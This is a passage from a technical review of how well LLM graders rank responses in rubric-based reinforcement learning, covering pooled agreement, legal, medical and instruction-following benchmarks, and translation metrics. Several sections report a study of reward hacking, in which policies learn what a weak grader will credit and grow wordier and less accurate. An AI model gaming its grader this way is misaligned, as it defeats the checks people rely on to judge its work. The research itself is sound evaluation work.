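An error rate of 15.5% is still high for close comparisons. With errors on 10% of verdicts, the grader in the previous section had a 60% chance of ranking a response that meets eight of ten criteria above one that meets seven. At 15.5%, that chance falls to about 55%, and the grader prefers the worse response 22% of the time. A grader can therefore match experts better than the experts match each other and still be unreliable on nearly equal responses.

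That calculation assumes the errors are spread evenly over the criteria. The result can be much better or worse if the errors are concentrated in a few criteria. Suppose four responses to one prompt are graded on 100 equally weighted criteria. All four meet the same 40, none meets another 40, and exactly two meet each of the remaining 20.

Grader D is right about the 80 criteria on which the responses don't differ. On each of the other 20, it gives all four responses the same verdict, "met" on ten criteria and "not met" on ten. Half of its verdicts on those 20 criteria are right, so 360 of its 400 verdicts are right.

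Grader E also gets 360 of 400 judgments right. It is right on all 20 criteria that separate the responses, but it misreads ten of the others in the same way for all four responses.

| | Grader D | Grader E |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Kappa, if its mistakes are evenly split between "met" and "not met" | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Agreement on the 20 criteria that separate the responses | 50% | 100% |
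| Order of the four responses | all tied | same as the expert's |
| Advantages in GRPO | all zero | same as the expert's |

Both graders have a higher kappa than any in the validation studies above, but only E gives any information about order, and it gives all of it. The arithmetic is the same if the 100 criteria come from ten prompts with ten criteria each. In both cases, a pooled figure mostly reflects agreement on criteria that don't affect the ranking.

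Pooled agreement does set a limit on how badly a grader can do where responses differ. If a share $s$ of the criteria separates the responses in a group and pooled agreement is $p$, then agreement on those criteria is at least

$$\frac{p - (1 - s)}{s}$$

With $p$ at 0.90 and $s$ at 0.2, the minimum is 0.5, which is Grader D's result. If the responses differ on 40% of the criteria, the minimum rises to 0.75. If they differ on 10%, it falls to zero. For the same pooled figure, the minimum therefore falls as the responses become more alike.

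Pooled kappa and macro-F1 also ignore criterion weights, which run from −10 to 10 in PRBench. An error on a criterion with a weight of 10 counts the same as an error on one with a weight of 1.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* gives an example of how differences between prompts can hide a pattern within them. Across all prompts and training checkpoints, responses that satisfied more of the rubric seemed to contain no more incorrect claims than others, or even fewer. This was misleading because hard prompts produced both low rubric scores and many errors. Among responses to the same prompt, those that satisfied more of the rubric tended to contain more incorrect claims.

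### Errors on borderline items

Whether real graders resemble D or E depends on where their errors fall. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) give evidence that disagreement is concentrated on a small set of hard items. They put 600 difficult questions to Gemini 3.1 Pro and had other models, given the true answers, mark each response correct or incorrect. They tested 60 grader designs, which combined ten models, three levels of instruction detail and two levels of reasoning effort.

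Average accuracy was 96.5%, and no design fell below 92.7%. All 60 designs agreed on 429 items, and at least 90% of them agreed on another 124. Agreement was lower on the remaining 47, which the researchers call ambiguous. Two designs that differed only in the model gave different verdicts on 4.1% of all items but on 36.5% of the ambiguous ones. The ambiguous items are 8% of the test but account for about 70% of these disagreements.

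Some of this follows from how the researchers defined the groups. If fewer than 90% of designs agree on an item, two designs picked at random must disagree on it at least 18% of the time. The accuracy figure also overstates how accurate the graders were. The researchers took the majority verdict as correct whenever at least 90% of the designs agreed, so no design could be counted wrong on the 429 unanimous items, and they settled only the 47 ambiguous ones by hand. The graders compared an answer with a known solution, which is simpler than applying a medical rubric. The researchers also found that design choices mattered more for rating a sentence's toxicity, their more subjective task, than for rating its sentiment.

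Graders with nearly equal accuracy made opposite kinds of mistakes. On items with at least 90% but not full agreement, GPT-5.5's errors were all correct answers marked wrong, while Gemini 3.7 Flash's were all wrong answers marked correct. More detailed instructions made graders stricter overall. Wrong answers marked correct made up 81.3% of errors under the shortest instructions and 52.4% under the longest. Uniform leniency cancels out in GRPO, but leniency on borderline content gives responses that nearly meet a criterion the same score as those that fully meet it.

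The grader errors in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* are largely of this kind. The researchers trained policies with one grader and then looked for criteria that it had credited and that three stronger models had unanimously rejected. They found 53,447 cases, which another model sorted by type:

- In 36.0%, the criterion had several parts and the response met only some of them.
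- In 34.6%, the grader credited something the response had left unstated.
- In 29.4%, the response covered a related point or the general topic instead of the specific claim.

Suppose a criterion for the fever question requires the dose by weight and the maximum number of doses a day. If one response gives both and another gives only the dose by weight, a grader that accepts partial answers marks the criterion as met for each response, so they score the same on it. The proportions were nearly the same for a weak grader and a strong one, although the weak one made about seven times as many of these errors.

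Repeated grading may not remove such errors. Xie and colleagues had their grader mark ten solutions ten times each, and its verdicts on whether an item was satisfied matched 98.3% of the time. In the larger sample, it disagreed with the human annotators on 10.7% of items. Most of these disagreements would therefore probably recur if grading were repeated, which makes them bias as the previous section uses the term, though some may be human mistakes. The 98.3% is an average over all items, and verdicts on uncertain criteria may vary more.

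It's plausible that graders make most of their errors on the criteria that separate responses to one prompt, though none of this proves it. For example, if a policy reliably gives the warning signs for fever, all its responses clearly meet that criterion. The responses are more likely to differ on a detail that some of them mention only in part, and graders are least reliable on such details.

### Agreement and the results of training

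A stronger test is whether graders with higher pooled agreement train better policies. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Measured against human experts, the graders' macro-F1 scores differed by only 3.9 points in medicine (76.3 and 80.2) and 5.6 points in science (74.5 and 80.1).

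The training runs differed more than that. At each checkpoint, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training grader had newly credited since the previous checkpoint and measured the share that all three reference models rejected. With the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science.

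The ranking was the same on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, an outside benchmark. The medical policy trained with the weak grader peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and then lost a quarter of its gain. The policy trained with the strong grader reached 0.319 and stayed near that level.

Higher agreement therefore accompanied better training results, but the size of the macro-F1 gap did little to predict how much those results would differ. The comparison includes only two graders, with one training run for each combination of grader and domain. The human check also used responses from older GPT-4 models, whereas the policy's own responses changed as it learned what the grader would accept.

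The graders differed more in how often they agreed with the three reference models on responses from the untrained policy. GPT-4o-mini matched the majority verdict on 82.9% of criteria in medicine and 75.8% in science, while GPT-OSS-120B matched it on 92.1% in both. This suggests that developers should validate a grader on the policy's own responses. However, the reference models may share mistakes, since each agreed with the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria, but their macro-F1 against human experts was only about 0.80.

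Xie and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics with three different graders and found smaller differences. The trained model's average score over six benchmarks was 72.5 with GPT-OSS-20B as the grader, 70.9 with Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct and 71.0 with the much smaller Qwen3-4B. They measured agreement with people only for GPT-OSS-20B, so their results can't show how closely kappa tracks training results.

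The medical data in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* allow a rough comparison. GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the reference models on 90.4% of criteria, and a Qwen3-30B-A3B model agreed on 61.9%. This 28-point gap corresponds to a gap of less than two points in the mathematics results. The two studies used different tasks and possibly different versions of the Qwen model. More important, Xie and colleagues also gave the policy a separate reward for reaching the known final answer, which a program can check. A poor grader could therefore do less damage in their study than in the medical one, where the rubric supplied the whole reward.

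Ranking a group can also become harder or easier during a run while the grader's kappa stays the same. In *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) train with GRPO and let the policy see part of the rubric while it writes. At the start, one response in a group of eight gets nearly the whole rubric, another gets none, and the rest get amounts in between. This guidance fades as training goes on, so quality probably varies more within early groups than within later ones, and a kappa measured at the start wouldn't reveal the change.

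High agreement also can't make up for missing criteria. In the medical run with the strong grader, the three reference models preferred the trained policy's responses on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% without it. The trained responses were more complete but less accurate and much wordier. In the rubrics the researchers analysed, 90.2% of the weight went to things a response should contain and little went to errors it should avoid, so a grader could agree with experts on every criterion and still reward this change.

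### The case for pooled agreement

Pooled agreement remains a sensible first test because it requires little expert work. Akyürek and colleagues compared three graders using 101 tasks, and Xie and colleagues used two annotators and 664 items. Experts judge each criterion separately and don't have to decide which of two good responses is better overall. The pooled figure includes every verdict, even those on criteria that all the responses meet, so a small sample gives a fairly precise estimate.

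Criterion-level results are also easy to audit, because when an expert and a grader disagree, a developer can read the criterion beside the response and see which of them applied it wrongly. A disagreement about which response is better overall may have many causes, including differences in what experts value. Criterion-level disagreements also point to specific repairs, such as splitting a two-part criterion or rewording one that the grader applies too broadly.

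Pooled agreement is most important for catching graders that misread rubrics. In the comparison with the reference models on medical prompts, Qwen3-30B-A3B credited criteria that the majority rejected in 37.1% of its verdicts, and rejected criteria that the majority credited in only 1.0%. A developer who saw only its high scores might think the policy was doing well. Before training, the comparison also ranked GPT-4o-mini below GPT-OSS-120B, which matched their order in the training results.

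In theory, pooled agreement ranks graders correctly if their errors are independent and spread evenly over criteria, though it doesn't give their accuracy on any particular group. The ranking may not hold when one grader's errors fall more often than another's on the criteria that separate responses, as with Graders D and E.

Some developers already have data they could use to check whether a grader ranks responses to the same prompt as experts do. PRBench has expert verdicts on two responses to each of 101 tasks. The researchers could score each response by adding up the weights of the criteria the experts judged it to meet, then count how often the grader prefers the same response as the experts. The two responses come from different models, so they probably differ more than rollouts from one policy, and the rubric may omit things that matter to an expert who compares the responses directly.

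## Expert comparisons of responses to the same prompt

PRBench's expert verdicts on two responses per task would support only a small test of ranking. Some studies from 2026 collect human judgments on up to ten responses to one prompt. Their results differ on whether a grader orders responses better by scoring each one or by comparing them. Much of that difference comes from how the better response was determined in each study.

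### Lawyers score and compare the same work

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JUDGMENTBENCH*, ran a direct test with experts. They took 30 tasks from a collection by Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for law firms. The tasks include writing an indemnification clause that favours the client more and analysing the weaknesses in a motion. For each task, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote outputs at three quality levels, prompted to be "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" on six qualities, including analytical depth, completeness and nuance. It wrote 50 versions at each level, so two lawyers rarely read the same text.

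The 51 lawyers had a median of ten years' experience. For each task, a lawyer read one output from each of the three levels, then either scored all three with the task's rubric or chose the better output in each pair, with no ties allowed. No lawyer used both methods on the same task. The study collected 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preferences, and the researchers checked how well each method recovered the order that the prompts were written to produce.

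| Measure | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman's correlation with the intended order, averaged over tasks | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Share of pairs that a single lawyer put in the intended order | 0.669 | 0.542 |
| Tasks on which the lawyers' combined judgments put excellent above intermediate | 29 of 30 | 17 of 30 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The correlations differ more than the single-lawyer figures do because they combine many judgments. About 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels on each task. If 17 people each choose correctly 67% of the time, independently, their majority is right about 93% of the time. Averaging more rubric scores helps only if the rubric rewards what separates the levels; otherwise the average converges to the wrong order. In GRPO a grader usually scores each rollout once, so the single-lawyer figures better reflect training,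 and they show a 13-percentage-point advantage for comparisons.

Each task's correlation also covers only three levels, so without ties it can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. Ordering the levels at random would give an average correlation of zero over 30 tasks, with a standard error of about 0.13, so the rubric's 0.150 is hard to distinguish from chance.

Whether comparing responses saves time depends on how many there are. Three responses need three judgments under either method, but eight need 28 pairwise comparisons or eight rubric scores. At the lawyers' speeds, comparing every pair of the eight would take 54 minutes, and scoring each response with a rubric would take 38.

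### Why the rubrics lost the order

About three-quarters of the time, two outputs from different levels earned the same points on a criterion. Excellent outputs earned more points than intermediate ones in 14.1% of comparisons and fewer in 10.5%, so they were ahead in only 57% of the comparisons where the points differed. Some of these differences reflect the lawyers rather than the outputs, because the comparisons include scores from different lawyers. On the few outputs that more than one lawyer scored, the lawyers' reliability was 0.442, which the researchers call moderate.

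If only a quarter of the criteria separate two responses, a grader with 90% pooled agreement could be right on as few as 60% of that quarter, according to the formula in the previous section.

The rubrics may also have measured the wrong things. Yang and colleagues matched 80% of 84 items from five rubrics to the six qualities in the prompt, but most of the matched items concerned completeness. If all three outputs cover the required points but differ in how well they reason about them, a list of required points will score them alike. The lawyers' scores spread over the whole range, which rules out the simple explanation that every output scored near the maximum.

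Penalties had little effect on the lawyers' rubric scores. Removing all deductions raised the share of tasks in which the excellent response scored above the intermediate one from 57% to 63%. When GPT-5.4 graded the same outputs automatically, however, its rubric scores had an average correlation of −0.250 with the intended order.

| Quality level | Points GPT-5.4 awarded | Points it deducted | Total |
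|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate | 9.4 | 1.9 | 7.5 |
| Good | 9.9 | 2.3 | 7.6 |
| Excellent | 10.3 | 3.0 | 7.3 |

GPT-5.4 awarded more points to better outputs, but its deductions rose even faster with quality. Without deductions, it ranked excellent outputs above intermediate ones on 83% of tasks, compared with 37% with them, and excellent above good on 57%, compared with 23%. This is probably because the grading instructions made it count every instance of a fault. Excellent outputs were typically about twice as long as intermediate ones, which gave it more places to find faults. Training with a grader like this would probably push the policy towards shorter outputs.

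Removing penalties isn't a general remedy, since *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* traced longer and less accurate answers to rubrics that gave errors too little weight. Capping the number of deductions per criterion, or adjusting deductions for the response's length, might still discourage errors without punishing thoroughness, but Yang and colleagues didn't test either.

### How far to trust the intended order

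Yang and colleagues take each text's quality from a word in the prompt used to generate it, not from an assessment of the finished text. They did this to avoid a circular test, since whichever method experts used to define quality, scoring or comparing, would have had an advantage. A lawyer with over 30 years of practice reviewed several ways of varying quality and judged that prompting produced realistic differences.

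Nevertheless, the output from the higher level was the longer one in 99.3% of pairs. A person who always picked the longer text would have matched the intended order far more often than the lawyers did.

To measure the effect, the researchers brought back 12 lawyers for 300 further comparisons. They kept the excellent output from a pair the lawyer had already judged and had the model write a new version of the weaker output that was longer than the excellent one. The lawyers had preferred the excellent output in 70.3% of the original pairs, but preferred it in only 43.7% of the new ones. The researchers then assumed that being longer helps an output as much as being shorter hurts it:

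$$p_{\text{before}} = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad p_{\text{after}} = 0.5 + Q - L$$

Here $L$ is the part of the preference associated with length and $Q$ is the rest. Solving gives 13.3 percentage points for $L$ and 7.0 for $Q$, so length is associated with about 66% of the 20.3-point advantage over chance. This estimate is rough because the 95% interval for the share not associated with length runs from 6% to 57%.

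Yang and colleagues don't call this length effect a bias. Good legal work is often longer because it considers more exceptions and competing readings, and the longer rewrites may have gained useful analysis. Lawyers also weren't more likely to prefer the intended output when the gap in length was larger. Still, the model implies that lawyers would prefer the excellent output 57.0% of the time if length were balanced. That is close to the 54.2% for rubric scores, but the two figures come from different samples and the follow-up didn't include rubric scoring.

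Lawyers with four to seven years of practice chose the intended output 74% of the time, while those with 20 years or more chose it 56% of the time. If the most senior lawyers are the best judges, this is another reason to doubt the intended order as a standard, though the groups were small and individuals varied widely.

Some automatic graders matched the intended order much more closely than the lawyers did. The researchers tested eight graders, and all of them matched it more closely when comparing responses than when scoring them with a rubric. The table gives the share of pairs that five of the graders put in the intended order.

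| Judge | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 0.669 | 0.542 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.599 | 0.427 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.702 | 0.449 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.820 | 0.533 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.852 | 0.446 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.890 | 0.465 |

Claude Opus 4.8 may be better than practising lawyers at recognising the prompt's effects on the text, including its length, without necessarily being better at judging legal work.

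A more relevant measure is how well a grader's order matches the lawyers' own. Yang and colleagues report it for two graders, separately for orders based on rubrics and on preferences. The average Spearman correlation for GPT-5.4 was 0.200 with rubrics and 0.375 with preferences. For GPT-5.4-mini it was 0.242 and 0.611. The rubric correlations are again hard to tell from chance, and the lawyers' rubric order itself barely followed the intended one.

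GPT-5.4-mini may have agreed with the lawyers more than GPT-5.4 did partly because its choices, like theirs, tracked surface features. The researchers tried to predict each grader's choices using only features such as word count, reading ease and the number of headings. On an accuracy scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the predictions scored 0.75 for GPT-5.4-mini, 0.67 for the lawyers and 0.57 for GPT-5.4.

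Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts changed all six qualities together, whereas a real brief may be thorough but unclear. When they had GPT-5.4 judge 1,500 pairs with mixed quality profiles, comparisons still recovered the intended order more often than rubrics did (0.58 against 0.45). They also say that different rubrics might do better, and they don't recommend abandoning rubrics, because a preference doesn't explain why one output is better. Their evidence is strong that these rubrics failed to separate the outputs, but weaker on how much better comparisons would do if length gave no clue to the intended order.

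### Studies where scoring did as well or better

*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether graders can tell how well responses follow instructions, such as a word limit or a request to write in the first person. It has 842 instructions with about seven responses each. The intended ranking is almost unrelated to length, since the preferred response is the longer one in 49% of pairs. One model wrote all the responses to a given instruction, so each set is more like a GRPO group than a pair of outputs from different models is.

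The researchers ranked responses by which constraints each one met. For most instructions, two people marked whether each response met each constraint, and a third settled their disagreements. Scripts checked the constraints a program could verify. One response ranked above another only if it met every constraint the other met and at least one more (Pareto dominance). People then reviewed each pair and discarded ambiguous ones, for example where both responses broke a constraint but the lower-ranked one broke it less badly. They kept 71.2% of the pairs, or about 11 per instruction, which is roughly half of all possible pairs.

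This orders responses more cleanly than a prompt label does, but it leaves out many comparisons a grader faces in training. If one response meets the word limit and the other has the right tone, neither dominates and the pair is excluded. The people who marked the responses were students and graduates with no special expertise in the subjects, and the researchers had removed instructions that needed specialist knowledge.

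Wen and colleagues tested 22 judges with Kendall's tau-b. Some judges gave a verdict on each constraint, and the researchers ranked the responses by the share of constraints met. In another test, judges compared every pair of whole responses. The table shows selected results, with separate F1 scores for constraints that responses followed and those they broke.

| Judge | F1, followed | F1, broken | Tau-b from verdicts | Tau-b from comparisons |
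|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.923 | 0.744 | 0.755 | not tested |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 | 0.609 | not tested |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.901 | 0.660 | 0.572 | 0.513 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.897 | 0.628 | 0.519 | 0.456 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.880 | 0.531 | 0.422 | 0.270 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.882 | 0.496 | 0.395 | 0.288 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.853 | 0.336 | 0.285 | 0.129 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.840 | 0.251 | 0.181 | 0.048 |

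Verdicts gave a better ordering for every judge in the table that was given both tests. Every dedicated reward model scored below 0.2. The human figure of 0.755 comes from people who had not worked on the benchmark's reference labels.

Verdicts have a smaller advantage on simple prompts. When the prompt was a single message, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored higher with comparisons (0.589 and 0.397) than with verdicts (0.561 and 0.359). Comparisons did worse when the prompt included earlier conversation or a system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before the user writes anything. In some of these cases, the user's request conflicts with the system prompt, which should take priority. Most judges preferred the responses that obeyed the user, and they ranked responses on this subset worse than random, with a tau-b of −0.474 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and −0.568 for GLM-4.6. In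 GRPO, such a grader would repeatedly reinforce the wrong responses.

In *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech*, Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin (2026) tested 12 open-weight models on replies that argue against hateful posts. Five researchers with a background in the subject had already scored each reply for relevance, coherence, aggressiveness and suitability. Using three styles of prompt, Alali and colleagues compared having the models score one reply at a time with having them judge which of two was better, with ties allowed.

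Neither comparing replies directly nor scoring them separately agreed better with the experts overall. The strongest single result came from Qwen 2.5 72B on coherence. Its kappa with the experts was 0.245 when it directly compared two replies to the same post, and 0.353 when the researchers converted its separate scores into preferences (95% interval for the gain: 0.053 to 0.163).

Four of the twelve models gave every reply the lowest score in almost every setup. In training, these scores would provide no signal, like those of Grader A in the theory section. But one of the four, Command R+, reached a kappa of about 0.2 on coherence when it compared two replies directly. A grader that produces only ties when it scores replies separately can therefore still provide some information about their order.

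In each of the three studies, the reference order resembles one of the methods under test.

| Study | Source of the reference order | Method that matched it better |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | a quality label in the prompt, which follows length | comparisons |
| Wen and colleagues | human verdicts on each constraint | verdicts |
| Alali and colleagues | experts' separate scores for each reply | neither overall; separate scores in the strongest setup |

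No expert in Alali and colleagues' data chose between two responses, a limit they state themselves. To settle the question, a study would need experts to directly compare responses of similar length from one model.

### Do better verdicts mean a better order?

The results from Wen and colleagues also help answer the question that the pooled studies left open. Ranking the 14 judges that gave verdicts by the average of their two F1 scores puts 89 of the 91 pairs of judges in the same order as ranking them by tau-b. This is good evidence that verdict accuracy predicts ranking fidelity when the judges differ widely in ability. However, the test favours pooled agreement, because the researchers scored the verdicts on the same responses that the judges then had to rank, and the reference order also came from verdicts.

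F1 for broken constraints separates the judges much better than F1 for followed constraints, ranging from 0.251 for Qwen-2.5-72B to 0.681 for Gemini 3 Pro. Responses followed 74.6% of the constraints, so a grader that marked every constraint as followed would have an F1 of about 0.85 for followed constraints but couldn't rank any responses. Qwen-2.5-72B has nearly that F1, and its tau-b is 0.181.

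A grader with a good pooled score can also make more ranking errors than one would expect. Gemini 3 Pro's average F1 is 0.795, close to the macro-F1 that the best graders reached against experts in medicine and law, though the tasks differ. Its tau-b of 0.609 means that it ordered roughly 80% of pairs correctly, if there are no ties. People had already removed the ambiguous cases from these pairs.

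In *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), Gemini 3 Flash graded university chemistry answers that people had already marked, and it matched the human graders on about 81% of verdicts. On one criterion, which most students met, its 93% agreement meant little because its kappa was zero. On another, for a partial explanation, it agreed with the human graders on only 5 of 32 students, with a kappa of −0.385, because it tended to give credit that they had withheld. Both criteria would count towards one pooled figure, but they would affect the order of the answers very differently.

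Wen and colleagues also tested majority voting over repeated judgments. With five votes, GLM-4.6's tau-b rose from 0.422 to 0.484, while Qwen-3-32B's rose only from 0.285 to 0.296. The weaker model's errors were probably mostly bias, which voting doesn't remove. Switching off GLM-4.6's extended reasoning lowered its tau-b to 0.284, a larger effect than voting had.

The judges also ranked responses less accurately when a stronger model had written them. The researchers attribute this to such responses being better and varying less, which fits the theory for close pairs.

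### Pairs from one prompt and pairs from different prompts

Alali and colleagues found that graders did better within one prompt than across prompts, although they might be expected to do worse because responses to one prompt differ less. They looked most closely at OLMo 2 32B, whose average agreement with the experts was the highest of the 12 models on single scores and on replies to the same post.

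| What OLMo 2 32B judged | Average kappa with the experts |
|---|---|
| Two replies to the same post | 0.107 |
| Two replies to different posts | 0.051 |
| One reply at a time, on the scoring scale | 0.056 |

These figures are averages over the four qualities and three styles of prompt. The figure for single scores uses a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, so it isn't directly comparable with the other two. All three figures are low. Two other models did better than OLMo 2 32B on replies to different posts.

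The same pattern appears when the grader scores each reply separately. When Qwen 2.5 72B's coherence scores were turned into preferences, their agreement with the experts had a kappa of 0.353 for pairs of replies to the same post and 0.076 for pairs of replies to different posts. This could be because the grader's or the experts' scores are shifted up or down by different amounts for different posts.

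The way the researchers built the pairs may also explain the result. They paired replies to different posts only if both used the same strategy, such as questioning or denouncing the hateful claim. Two replies to the same post probably often used different strategies, which may have made them easier to tell apart. The experts' scores are also coarse. On coherence, 95% of the replies scored 1 or 2 out of 5, and about half of all pairs about the same post were ties. So the study shows that agreement can be higher within a prompt than across prompts, but it doesn't show that close pairs are easy to rank.

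When prompts differ in difficulty, pooling them can make two judges look more alike than they are. Rao and Callison-Burch had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash mark reports from three AI research systems against 931 criteria for 65 questions. The judges' pooled kappa was 0.53. For each system, the correlation between their scores across questions was between 0.54 and 0.82, so they largely agreed about which questions were hard. They agreed less about which system was best. Both put Google's system ahead of OpenAI's, but the gap was statistically significant only for Claude Sonnet 4.5. An older judge, Claude Sonnet 3.5, had put OpenAI's slightly ahead. The test compared the judges with one another and not with experts, so it doesn't show which of them was right.

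### How often experts agree with each other

All these comparisons assume that experts share a ranking that a grader could match. The lawyers' preferences support this assumption only weakly. Yang and colleagues found that a lawyer's choice matched the majority of the other lawyers who had judged the same task and the same two quality levels 66.2% of the time. Two individual lawyers agreed 55.3% of the time.

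That second figure is about what chance would produce if the lawyers shared only a general tendency to choose the intended output. If each lawyer chooses it 66.9% of the time, independently of the others, two lawyers will agree on $0.669^2 + 0.331^2$, or 55.7%, of pairs. The data therefore show no extra agreement about particular tasks. But the lawyers mostly read different versions of each output, so some of their disagreement may reflect real differences between the texts.

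Physicians who read identical responses agreed more. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ClinAlign*, collected 7,034 medical questions that people had put to AI models, each with two responses, and had three physicians choose the better one. All three agreed on 55.2% of the pairs and split two to one on the rest. If they had chosen at random, all three would have agreed 25% of the time. Agreement between any two physicians averaged about 70%.

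Lyu and colleagues report an overall kappa of 0.47, with values between 0.42 and 0.51 for individual pairs of physicians. With only two possible answers, 70% agreement would give a kappa of at most about 0.40, so the higher reported value suggests that the physicians also had a third option, such as a tie. Lyu and colleagues used the majority choice as the clinical standard, but on 44.8% of the response pairs, one of the three physicians had disagreed with that choice.

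The original users had also said which response they preferred, and the physicians agreed with them only 60% to 64% of the time. A grader tested on ordinary users' preferences may therefore rank medical answers differently than doctors would. The physicians' agreement with each other may overstate how well experts would agree on rollouts from a single model, because the responses they compared came from different models.

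Agreement between models is a poor guide to agreement with experts. On pairs of replies to the same post, OLMo 2 32B's average kappa was 0.390 with the other 11 models and 0.107 with the experts. On coherence, under one style of prompt, its kappa was 0.764 with Llama 3.3 70B and 0.214 with the experts. The gap was widest on suitability, where its kappa reached 0.746 with another model but did not exceed 0.042 with the experts in any setting. A developer who checks a grader only against stronger models could therefore find high agreement on rankings that experts disagree with.

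## Evidence from machine translation

Since 2008 the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has run a task in which teams submit automatic graders, called metrics, and the organisers compare the metrics' scores with people's ratings. The data suit the question of ranking because people rate a dozen or more translations of the same source text, produced by different systems.

### How translators mark errors

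For English–German and Chinese–English in 2023, professional translators evaluated translations using Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). The translator highlights each error, names its category and rates its severity. *Results of WMT23 Metrics Shared Task* (Freitag, Mathur and colleagues, 2023) assigns 5 penalty points to a major error, 1 to a minor error, 0.1 to a minor punctuation error and 25 to text too garbled to analyse. A translation's score is the sum of these points, so an error-free translation scores 0.

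MQM works like a rubric with only negative criteria, and it uses the same list of errors for every text. The choice of weights can still change how two translations rank. WMT (2026) counts a major error as 10 points and a minor one as 2.5, so a translation with four minor errors ties with one that has a single major error. Under the 2023 weights, the translation with four minor errors ranks higher.

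### Agreement across sources and within one source

*Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?* (Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to state the ranking problem clearly. It uses WMT data from 2022 and 2023. The 2023 data has 5,520 English–German translations, 9,840 Hebrew–English and 17,655 Chinese–English, or 12 to 15 translations of each source. Across all the datasets, including a set of chat translations, annotators found no errors in 19.1% to 63.2% of the translations.

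Agrawal and colleagues computed the Spearman correlation between metric and human scores both pooled over all translations and within each source, averaging the within-source results. They then repeated the within-source calculation using only sources whose translations were all free of major errors. Because few sources qualify, they computed the other two correlations on ten random samples of the same size from the full data, so sample size cannot explain any drop.

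The table covers six of their 14 metrics on English–German. GEMBA-MQM prompts GPT-4 to list errors as an MQM annotator would, BLEU counts word sequences shared with a human translation, and the other four are models trained on human ratings.

| Metric | Pooled | Within one source | Within one source, all versions good |
|---|---|---|---|
| xCOMET-XXL | 0.716 | 0.481 | 0.326 |
| MetricX-23-QE | 0.681 | 0.470 | 0.292 |
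| GEMBA-MQM | 0.621 | 0.462 | 0.368 |
| COMET | 0.584 | 0.461 | 0.202 |
| CometKiwi-XXL | 0.504 | 0.456 | 0.327 |
| BLEU | 0.190 | 0.303 | 0.146 |

The top five metrics differ by 0.21 in the pooled column but by only 0.025 within a source. A developer who chose xCOMET-XXL over CometKiwi-XXL for its pooled correlation would have gained almost nothing in ranking. Pooled correlation also predicts the last column poorly. Of the 91 pairs of metrics, 67 have the same order in both columns, but nearly half of those include at least one of the three weakest metrics. Among the 11 metrics with a pooled correlation above 0.5, only 34 of 55 pairs keep their order. Some of these changes in order are noise, since the within-source figures varied by 0.03 to 0.06 between random samples.

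BLEU is the exception, because it does better at comparing translations of the same source than translations of different sources. Agrawal and colleagues attribute this to the fact that it was originally used to compare translations of the same text. BLEU's average for a source probably also depends on how closely systems match the wording of the human reference, which would shift the scores of all translations of that source together. GRPO removes such shifts.

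The first drop, from pooled to within-source figures, depends partly on the measure. Agrawal and colleagues also report Pearson correlations, which reflect the spacing between scores that GRPO uses. On that measure, six of the 14 metrics score higher within a source than pooled, with CometKiwi-XXL rising from 0.411 to 0.531. The second drop, when every translation is good, appears for all 14 metrics on both measures. Restriction of range would produce this drop, but the human scores also contribute to it. A single translator rated each English–German segment, and translations without major errors have closely grouped scores with many ties.

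#### Finding error-free translations

Because good translations are hard to rank, Agrawal and colleagues also ran a simpler test of whether a metric gives its top score to translations in which the annotators found no errors. Nine of 15 metrics never did. GEMBA-MQM did best, with F1 scores of 0.60 on English–German and 0.68 on Hebrew–English. But half of the Hebrew–English translations are error-free, so a metric that called every one of them perfect would have an F1 of 0.67.

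GEMBA-MQM also often reported no errors in GPT-4's translations where people had found some. This matters for ranking rollouts from one policy only if the grader favors particular phrasings that some rollouts contain more often than others.

### Metrics in 2025 and 2026

Agrawal and colleagues tested metrics from 2023 or earlier, and language models have improved greatly since then. But newer evaluations still show weak ranking among translations of the same source text.

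*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 task, in which 48 automatic raters scored translations in 16 language pairs. For 14 of the pairs, annotators used Error Span Annotation (ESA), marking errors without naming categories and then setting a slider from 0 to 100. The organisers measured ranking separately for each source segment, using the version of pairwise accuracy that gives credit for ties.

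Large language models were the best at identifying which translation system was better overall. They were worse at ranking translations of the same segment than three older metrics, YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore, which measure how closely a translation resembles a human reference. A lot of noise in the language models' scores would explain both results, because noise averages out over hundreds of segments but not on a single one. GRPO also compares scores within a single prompt, which is similar to comparing translations of one segment.

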